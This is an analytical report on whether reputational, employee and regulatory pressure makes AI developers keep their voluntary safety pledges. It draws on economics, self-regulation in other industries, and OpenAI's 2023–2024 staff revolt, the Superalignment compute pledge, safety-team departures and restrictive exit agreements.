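# Reputational, employee and regulatory pressure as informal enforcement of AI safety pledges

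## Why a public safety pledge might bind a company

AI developers are the companies that build and train large AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 many of them have published safety pledges, which are statements of what they will do, or refrain from doing, to limit the danger from their models. Some pledges commit a company to little more than testing a model before release. Others would be very expensive to keep, because they commit the company to stop training a model that it cannot make safe. The companies wrote the pledges themselves and can rewrite them, and no statute backed the first ones.

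A company might keep a public safety pledge that no court enforces because breaking it would lose the company researchers, customers and the goodwill of governments. Informal enforcement is this kind of pressure, in which staff, customers, investors, the press or officials penalize a company for breaking a pledge without a court ordering it to comply. The idea is appealing for AI because the technology moves faster than legislation. But the expected losses deter a company only if they are at least as large as what it stands to gain by breaking the pledge. Economists were working out that condition for ordinary commerce by 1980.

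### Pledges, frameworks and thresholds

The most detailed pledges appear in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous) and the safeguards that each threshold calls for. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

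Under a typical framework, the developer picks a danger, such as a model helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests how close a new model comes to it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to protect its weights from theft, because anyone who holds these numbers, which make up the trained model, can run it. The developer also has to put up barriers that keep users from getting the dangerous help. A pause pledge commits the developer to stop training or releasing models if it cannot put the required safeguards in place in time. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting release in nine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a pause pledge, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures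 that keep the risk acceptable. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk.

Several frameworks also contain a research-automation threshold, the point at which AI does or greatly speeds up the work of AI researchers. Developers define this point differently, and small differences in wording matter. In the third version of its RSP, from February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed the ambiguity, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not of researchers' productivity. Suppose that a company's researchers get twice as much done with AI help, but its models improve only a third faster because experiments still have to wait for computing time. The company would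 have crossed a threshold based on productivity, but under Anthropic's definition it is still short of it, and any safeguards tied to the threshold are not yet due.

### How a broken pledge turns into a loss

According to the argument for informal enforcement, a company that publishes a pledge gives outsiders a standard for judging its conduct. If the company breaks the pledge, somebody will notice, and people who learn of the breach will withdraw something the company needs or press others to do so. The company expects this and decides that breaking the pledge is not worth it. If any of these steps fails, the pledge no longer binds the company.

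Outsiders have difficulty noticing a broken pledge because most of what a framework regulates happens inside the company, such as how hard the testers pushed a model or who could have copied its weights. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' documents, also found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent on the review's scale, triple the median score. Even the developer may be unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider who suspected otherwise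 would have had little evidence to check.

A breach that becomes public can hurt a company in three ways, of which the loss of staff has the most developed theory. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, examined why AI researchers had been able to change their employers' decisions. He used a standard account of bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing harm to oneself. By that measure AI researchers were strong, because their employers could not operate with only a few of these highly skilled people and would struggle to replace them. Estimates of the world's AI talent pool started at about 22,000 people. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which Belfield took as a sign of a shortage. Many of the companies also sold to consumers, so a public quarrel with staff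 could reduce their sales. Researchers seemed willing to use this power. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16 percent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers overall.

Belfield's best-known case is Project Maven, a contract under which Google supplied AI to the US Department of Defense. The contract became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew it. Other campaigns achieved less. Staff at several companies wrote open letters against work for US immigration agencies, and the dispute was still unresolved when Belfield wrote. He chose his cases to illustrate a phenomenon, so they do not show how often such campaigns succeed. He also described what weakened the researchers' bargaining position. Few belonged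 to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after leaving. Universities were also training more researchers each year, which would make each one easier to replace unless demand kept pace.

Breaking a pledge could also damage a company's standing with customers, investors and the public. A bank that buys AI services has to accept many of the developer's assurances without being able to check them, including those about data handling and catastrophic risk, and a broken promise on one subject could make it doubt the others. Investors might mark down the shares of a company whose statements they no longer believe. Consumers can easily switch to a rival's chatbot, but they may not do so over an untested safeguard that has never affected them.

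Regulatory pressure comes from what governments might do if a company breaks its pledge. Officials who had accepted voluntary pledges in place of legislation might decide to legislate after all, or an agency might open an inquiry or give its contracts to other companies. Most breaches may bring no government response, but one that happens to catch a legislature's attention could do the company more harm than all the other consequences.

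### When the costs are large enough

The condition for a pledge to hold fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that others see a breach. Let *T*, *U* and *R* be the talent, trust and regulatory costs that follow if they do, and let *G* be what the company gains by breaking the pledge, for example by releasing a model months earlier. A company that weighs only these things keeps the pledge if

*p* × (*T* + *U* + *R*) ≥ *G*.

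The expected losses from a breach scale with *p*, the chance of discovery. If outsiders would catch only one breach in ten, the losses from being caught have to be ten times the gain to deter it. A single *p* is a simplification, because staff can see things that customers and officials cannot. If only the research team knows of a breach, only *T* applies until someone tells outsiders. Letting outsiders look inside the company raises *p*, which is one reason to want embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have access similar to an employee's. Some developers have begun to admit them.

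The inequality is a version of a result from the economics of self-enforcing agreements, which no outside party polices. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) states that a party abandons such an agreement if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. For a developer, the gains from continuing are the staff, customers and official goodwill it would otherwise lose.

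Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked this out for a firm that promises high quality and is tempted to deliver low quality at the same price. Their model assumes the best conditions for reputation to work. Every buyer learns of the cheating at once, nobody forgets, and the firm never again sells anything whose quality buyers cannot check beforehand. In the terms used above, *p* is 1. Even then, the firm keeps its promise only if it earns a profit margin on future sales. If competition has pushed its price down to its costs, it loses nothing when those sales end, so it cheats.

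How large a margin depends on how the firm values the future. Write *h* for the yearly profit from honest dealing, *c* for the profit from one year of cheating and *r* for the interest rate. Honest dealing is worth *h*/*r* today and cheating is worth *c*/(1 + *r*), so the firm stays honest as long as

*c*/*h* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 5 percent the right-hand side is 21, so a year of cheating would have to bring in 21 times the honest yearly profit to be worthwhile. This helps explain why so much trade works without lawsuits. A firm that cares less about later years effectively applies a higher rate, and at 50 percent the threshold falls to 3. A developer that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry is in a similar position.

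*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to model rivals racing for a large prize, a situation neither of the other two papers covers. At every step, each team can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster by a factor *s*, at the risk that a disaster wipes out its winnings. When the probability of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), everyone would be better off if all teams took precautions, but recklessness spreads because reckless teams do better individually. If *s* is 1.5, that range runs from 33 to 78 percent.

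Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be careful. If a team broke its promise, either the partner it had deceived or an outside institution could slow it down, though a partner that did so also lost some speed. Promises backed by this punishment improved the outcome, and Han and colleagues concluded that a voluntary approach needs some form of enforcement to be effective. The nearest real equivalent to the punishment is probably a research team resigning. But they also assumed that careful teams can easily tell who has cheated, which is generous given how vague actual frameworks are.

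### Breaking a pledge and changing it

A company breaches a pledge when it violates one that is still in force. It can instead revise the pledge first, so that the same act no longer contradicts it. A company that finds a pledge too burdensome may choose whichever option loses it less. If *V* is the company's loss from revising, the pledge constrains it only when *V* and *p* × (*T* + *U* + *R*) are both at least as large as *G*. Even a heavy penalty for breach therefore does not constrain a company that would lose less than *G* by revising.

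A company can usually revise a public safety framework with little penalty, even though it tends to announce the change. Critics can show a breach by comparing the company's conduct with its words, but to object to a revision they have to argue that the new rule is worse than the old one, on technical questions where the company knows more and has had time to prepare its reasons. Developers also reserve the right to make changes from the start, and METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks. Anthropic (2026) described its RSP as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the third version. Some developers go further and include an escape clause, which lets them lower their safeguards without breaching or revising the framework if competitors do not match those safeguards.

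Revisions to a safety pledge are often improvements. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP from September 2023 onward, and not all of them were retreats. One of the 2026 versions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, the power to approve the outsiders who review Anthropic's risk reports. A developer should also be able to drop a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Retreats are hard to punish because outsiders can mistake them for improvements like these.

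An episode from 2024 shows both courses. The first RSP required Anthropic to test its models at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and in the new version of the policy it lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests are worse. The delay harmed nobody, Anthropic reported it voluntarily, and its reason for the change is sensible, but it still responded to a missed deadline by relaxing the requirement.

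### What other industries show

Researchers have measured how much companies in other fields lose when they break rules or promises, and the loss depends heavily on whom the breach harms. They usually measure how far a company's share price falls when the news comes out, adjust for movements in the market as a whole, and subtract the expected fines, damages and clean-up bills. The remainder is the market's estimate of lost reputation, meaning future business that will go elsewhere or come on worse terms.

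Companies that pollute seem to suffer little or no reputational loss beyond their legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that violated environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured price changes over two days around the first press report. Share values fell by 1.69 percent on average when an allegation was first reported. The losses rose with the size of the eventual fine or damage award and did not vary with the type of harm. The sample is old and favors cases that newspapers chose to report. However, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and repeated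 the analysis on more recent violations, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Reputation matters more in cases of accounting fraud. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied companies that had falsified their financial statements, and attributed 66.6 percent of the resulting loss in value to reputation. This reputational loss was more than seven and a half times the legal penalty. Karpoff and his co-authors attribute the difference to the fact that fraud harms those who do business with the company. Investors who bought shares on false figures, or suppliers who extended credit on them, will ask for better terms next time. Pollution mostly harms people who can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, because they never dealt with it, while its customers still receive the same product.

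The closest precedent for a set of written safety commitments comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American public opinion of chemical companies fell over the following years. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, whose codes contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to adopt the codes, but one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

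King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether shame and peer pressure were enough. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, and they advised caution about it. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were also more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that companies can use a shared code as cover.

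Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in the period, so some pressure was working, but it did not work better on the companies that had signed. King and Lenox contrasted this with American nuclear power. Its operators had a self-regulatory body that one scholar judged highly successful, but they also faced a federal regulator that could order a plant to shut. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programs rely on coercion from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

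Those codes contained few numbers that a company could miss. Corporate climate targets do contain such numbers, and Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets fell due in 2020. Of these, 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320, almost a third, had stopped reporting on it. Finnair was one of those that stopped, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). When 2020 came, the airline's financial statements did not mention the old target, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Jiang and colleagues could work out the outcome for some of the companies that had stopped reporting, and found that 63 percent of those would have missed their targets.

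The press covered only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted the failure in their own reports, and none of the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in the companies' share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet the same companies had enjoyed better media sentiment and ratings when they announced the targets.

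Two of the three failures that reached the press were those of Kraft Heinz and FedEx. The headlines mentioned the missed targets, and in the days around the articles the companies' shares fell by 5.8 and 4.2 percent relative to the market. Two cases prove little, and other news could have moved the prices, but they suggest that the costs can be real once *p* gets close to 1. Jiang and colleagues point out that the cases also suggest a perverse incentive, since the companies whose shares fell were the ones that had been honest. Disappearances, the equivalent of revising an AI pledge, were more common in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies under more pressure lose less by dropping a target than by missing it.

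### Which pattern AI pledges resemble

The people most exposed to a dangerous AI model are members of the public who have no contract with its developer. For customers, a broken safety pledge is therefore closer to pollution than to fraud. A software firm that pays for access to a model gets the same product whether or not the developer finished its biological-weapons tests, so if Karpoff's explanation is right, the developer should lose little of its customers' trust. The polluters in those studies still paid fines. A developer under purely informal enforcement pays none, so it faces a smaller penalty than they did unless officials step in.

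Staff fit the fraud pattern better. An engineer who took a job partly because of a pause pledge, and turned down another offer to do so, accepted terms that the company later dropped. She is a trading partner in the relevant sense, and the labor she can withdraw is scarce. She may also learn of a breach before anyone outside the company does. This supports Belfield's view that researchers hold the power, provided they care about the pledge and are free to talk about it.

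It is less clear whether outsiders would notice a broken pledge. Climate targets specify a number and a year, yet almost a third of them vanished without a single news story. Most commitments in AI safety frameworks are vaguer. But there are only about a dozen AI developers to watch instead of a thousand companies, and reporters write about them daily. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with heavier coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less, though companies that attract coverage may differ in other ways too. Close attention should make it difficult for a developer like OpenAI or Anthropic to drop a commitment quietly, but it does less to prevent an open revision with a reasoned explanation.

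The frameworks of 2023 to 2025 are designed much like the early Responsible Care program, with each company choosing its own thresholds and largely judging its own compliance. That program is a discouraging precedent because it had no measurable effect on its members' emissions relative to other companies'. But neither King and Lenox nor the studies of share prices and climate targets measured resignations, and chemical companies in the 1990s did not depend on a few hundred people whom a competitor would have hired the same week. Only the AI companies' own history can show how strongly the risk of losing staff binds them to their pledges.

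## OpenAI's staff revolt, compute pledge and safety departures, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023 almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and within days he was back. This is good evidence for Belfield's view that AI researchers can force a decision on their employer. But the staff were defending Altman against the directors whose job was to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI's leading safety researchers left one at a time the following year, and the company kept growing.

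### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and owed its duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Natasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified in 2026 that she had thought the organization was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Such a board could be a stronger check on a company than any outside critic, because it could demand information and dismiss the chief executive.

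On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave almost no detail. The reasons emerged slowly, many of them in 2026 at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss him, described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, confirmed that he had written the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner had said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

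Most employees knew little of this when they chose sides. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97 percent) had signed an open letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The signers demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their warning that they otherwise "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under the two men.

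The signers had very strong bargaining power by Belfield's measure. OpenAI could not have operated with only the 23 people who had not signed, and the signers could leave for Microsoft, which had already hired Altman and Brockman.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had removed him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed. A law firm investigated and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she had worried that the new directors lacked comparable safety experience. The nonprofit kept control of the company when OpenAI restructured in 2025. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a 2026 website critical of the company, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's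 board.

Staff had money at stake as well. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion valuation that GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* recorded for that April. Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that the dismissal had put the deal in doubt. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale was going ahead again after his return and put its size at up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. If employees had sold all of that in equal parts, each would have received about $1.3 million. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because other investors could sell too and some employees surely held far more than others.

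It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because the signers had other reasons too. Sutskever signed the letter even though it opposed a decision he had helped make, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for advanced AI, was among the first to sign. Its author also spoke to a signer who had changed their mind once more information came out. Toner said many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

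These shareholdings also give staff a financial reason, which outside critics lack, not to enforce a safety pledge. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company in 2026, acknowledged that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). If a pledge delays a product, it may lower the value of shares like his. An employee who insists that the company keep the pledge then bears part of the loss, and one who resigns in protest may give up unvested shares.

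### The 20 percent compute pledge

In July 2023, four months before the revolt, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it had no solution to this problem. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. They planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute, the processing power of specialized chips.

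OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Leike said that day that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The pledge had a number and a deadline, which most commitments in safety frameworks lack.

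It was unclear exactly how much computing power OpenAI had pledged. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Readers also disagreed about whether the pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or later purchases too. On the narrower reading, the whole pledge would amount to 2 percent of the company's compute if that compute grew tenfold. OpenAI had not reserved the pledged compute for Superalignment either. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count the compute they used towards the total.

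On any of these readings, the Superalignment team received little compute. About half a dozen people told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had an ordinary budget, reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

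This makes a breach likely but hard to prove. A company that had always planned to supply most of the compute in the fourth year could argue that it was on schedule until July 2027. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". His wording drew on the original announcement's mention of other teams, but it replaced research on controlling superintelligence with safety work in general, which could include the tests OpenAI runs on any product before release. This made the 20 percent pledge much easier to meet, and outsiders had no figures to check it against.

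### The departures of 2024

On May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike posted "I resigned" the same day. At least three other people known for safety work had already left that year, according to Fortune (2024). William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

Leike gave his reasons on Friday. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Kahn's article on the missing compute appeared four days later. By then OpenAI had told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding Superalignment and moving them to other work.

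The staff revolt may have contributed to the team's end. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and people familiar with the team told Kahn that Sutskever had been its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the fight with the board, but another disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the employees who signed the letter helped to weaken their own company's safety pledge, though few can have intended it.

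Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favored rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on how to control future ones. That position is defensible, since researchers can learn things from a real system that they cannot learn by speculating about a future one. But in July 2023 OpenAI had said that controlling superintelligence needed its own team and a fifth of its compute, and Altman and Brockman did not explain what had changed.

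More people left over the summer. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI who had resigned in April, estimated that the company had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 remained. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024) published the estimate that August in *Exodus at OpenAI* and named eight of those who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's motives. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

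OpenAI also lost people outside safety research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, reported that two senior executives had left and that Brockman had gone on sabbatical. In October Brundage resigned too, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved most of its staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). Members of the team could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell, who had worked on it, saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left.

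Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". This may explain why the departures achieved so much less than the letter of November 2023. The letter's 747 signers jointly threatened to leave unless the board met their demand. The safety researchers resigned over several months, and some explained their reasons only afterwards, when OpenAI could no longer keep them by changing course. There were also far fewer of them. Kokotajlo estimated about 14, less than 1 percent of the roughly 1,700 people OpenAI employed by October 2024.

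### What the departures cost OpenAI

Investors did not visibly punish OpenAI. They went ahead with the late 2023 share purchase at the $86 billion valuation they had agreed before the fight with the board. In October 2024, five months after Superalignment ended, the company raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. At the trial in May 2026, one of OpenAI's lawyers valued the nonprofit's stake, a little over a fifth of the company, at $200 billion. That implies a total value of nearly $900 billion, about ten times the late 2023 valuation.

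Customers did not leave in noticeable numbers either. OpenAI expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, and its revenue for 2026 is about $50 billion.

These figures do not rule out a financial loss from the departures, because enthusiasm for AI was also raising the value of other developers. No one can isolate such a loss as Karpoff and his co-authors did, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when Leike resigned. The company might have been worth somewhat more if he had stayed, but any loss was too small to notice beside its growth.

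OpenAI also kept hiring, adding nearly 1,000 employees in the year after the revolt and reaching about 4,500 by 2026. It could still attract some of the most sought-after people in the field. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

OpenAI's clearest loss was expertise, some of which went to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, the month he resigned. Todor Markov, another researcher on Goldman's list, also went to work there. People who study how to control future AI are useful to a company that sells present-day models. As Goldman pointed out, their research has produced some of the best methods for stopping a chatbot from writing malware or helping to make a biological weapon.

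Researchers evidently also move to Anthropic for reasons other than broken pledges, which might include pay, colleagues or the quality of its models. A quarter of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind now go there, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), even though DeepMind had no public break with its safety researchers like the one at OpenAI in 2024. The number of people OpenAI lost over the compute pledge is hard to measure because only a few have explained in public why they left.

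In the inequality, the talent cost *T* was real but probably modest, and the gain *G* was whatever OpenAI earned by using the chips for something else. The managers who refused the team's requests may not have foreseen that both of its leaders would resign. After the resignations, they could have offered the remaining 25 people the missing compute, but they closed the team instead. Either they thought the chips were worth more elsewhere or they no longer believed in the project.

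### Punishment or the loss of critics

If resignations hurt a company, it can be expected to try to prevent more of them, and OpenAI did make some changes. In May 2024 it created a committee to make recommendations on safety and security for all its projects, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. After the press exposed exit agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company, OpenAI also promised to change them. These changes did not restore the Superalignment team or give its former members the promised compute, and in October the company also disbanded its AGI Readiness team.

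Resignations could also make the next pledge easier to break, because the people who care most about safety are likely to leave first. Kokotajlo thought this was already happening. He told Goldman that the people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", and that the majority's views and incentives shaped what counted as reasonable inside the company. Recruitment would strengthen the effect. More than half of the 1,700 people at OpenAI in October 2024 had joined since the revolt. Anyone hired after May 2024 could have read Leike's posts before accepting the job, and people troubled by the posts were presumably less likely to accept.

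Some safety researchers stayed, and Kokotajlo said a number of his friends had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. He regretted not leaving sooner, and did not think he should have stayed to argue. If managers had already stopped listening to the researchers who resigned, OpenAI lost little internal opposition when they left. Campbell's case also shows that a company can lose its critics by closing their team, even if they never decide to protest.

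Several former employees objected to OpenAI's conduct after leaving. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and that Markov questioned in a declaration whether Altman was sincere about OpenAI's charter, which had committed the company to safety research and to avoiding a reckless race. Campbell testified at the trial. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the company had abandoned its mission.

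The departures most clearly affected *p*, the chance that others learn of a breach. The team had been short of compute for months, but the public learned this only when Leike resigned and others who knew the details began talking to reporters. A resignation can matter even if the company easily replaces the person, because it prompts questions outsiders had not thought to ask. But people who have left cannot see later internal decisions, and what they know soon goes out of date.

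The evidence from 2024 suggests that the departures removed critics from OpenAI more than they punished the company. OpenAI had no visible financial losses or trouble recruiting, but it closed two teams that worked on long-term risks and lost the people best placed to complain. The loss of critics was not permanent. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that by October 2026 elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside the AI companies, including OpenAI. In September 2026, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board.

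## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblowers of 2024

Customers and officials cannot penalize an AI company for breaking a safety pledge unless they know about it, and the people who know are mostly its employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it and warned them that they could lose their shares if they refused. It dropped this practice within six days of a news story about it. The pressure worked quickly, but it protected the employees' own pay, and the agreements had not broken any safety pledge. People who want to report a broken pledge still have weak legal protection.

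### How the agreements kept people quiet

OpenAI employees often get most of their pay as equity in the company, which vests, or becomes fully theirs, over several years. They tend to assume that the company can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back last year's salary.

On May 17, 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike left, Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which showed that this assumption was wrong. The article described an agreement that barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

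Piper's second article, which Vox published on May 22 with key documents, described how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign exit agreements. A letter gave them 60 days to sign or lose their equity, and in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks to review it, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then warned him that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares, so he would have kept his shares but been unable to sell them. OpenAI's incorporation documents gave it complete discretion over who could take part in these sales and allowed it to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

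Most departing employees signed OpenAI's exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Few people would make his choice, because a person who speaks out bears all the losses but shares the benefit with everyone else.

The agreements lowered *p*, the chance that others learn of a breach. They also hid the reason for former staff's silence, so an outsider who heard no complaints from them could easily have concluded that they had none.

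### Six days in May

Sam Altman apologized on May 18, the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox published on May 22 made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023, and Kwon's signature was on a letter that gave the 60-day deadline. Altman, Kwon and another executive took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the practice,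 Fortune reported.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and releasing most people who had already agreed to it.

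The release did not apply where the promise was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize the employee. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether everyone had received the message, because people who were still bound could not say so. Vox noted that OpenAI had not yet promised to keep tender offers open to its critics, though a spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that the company expected this to continue.

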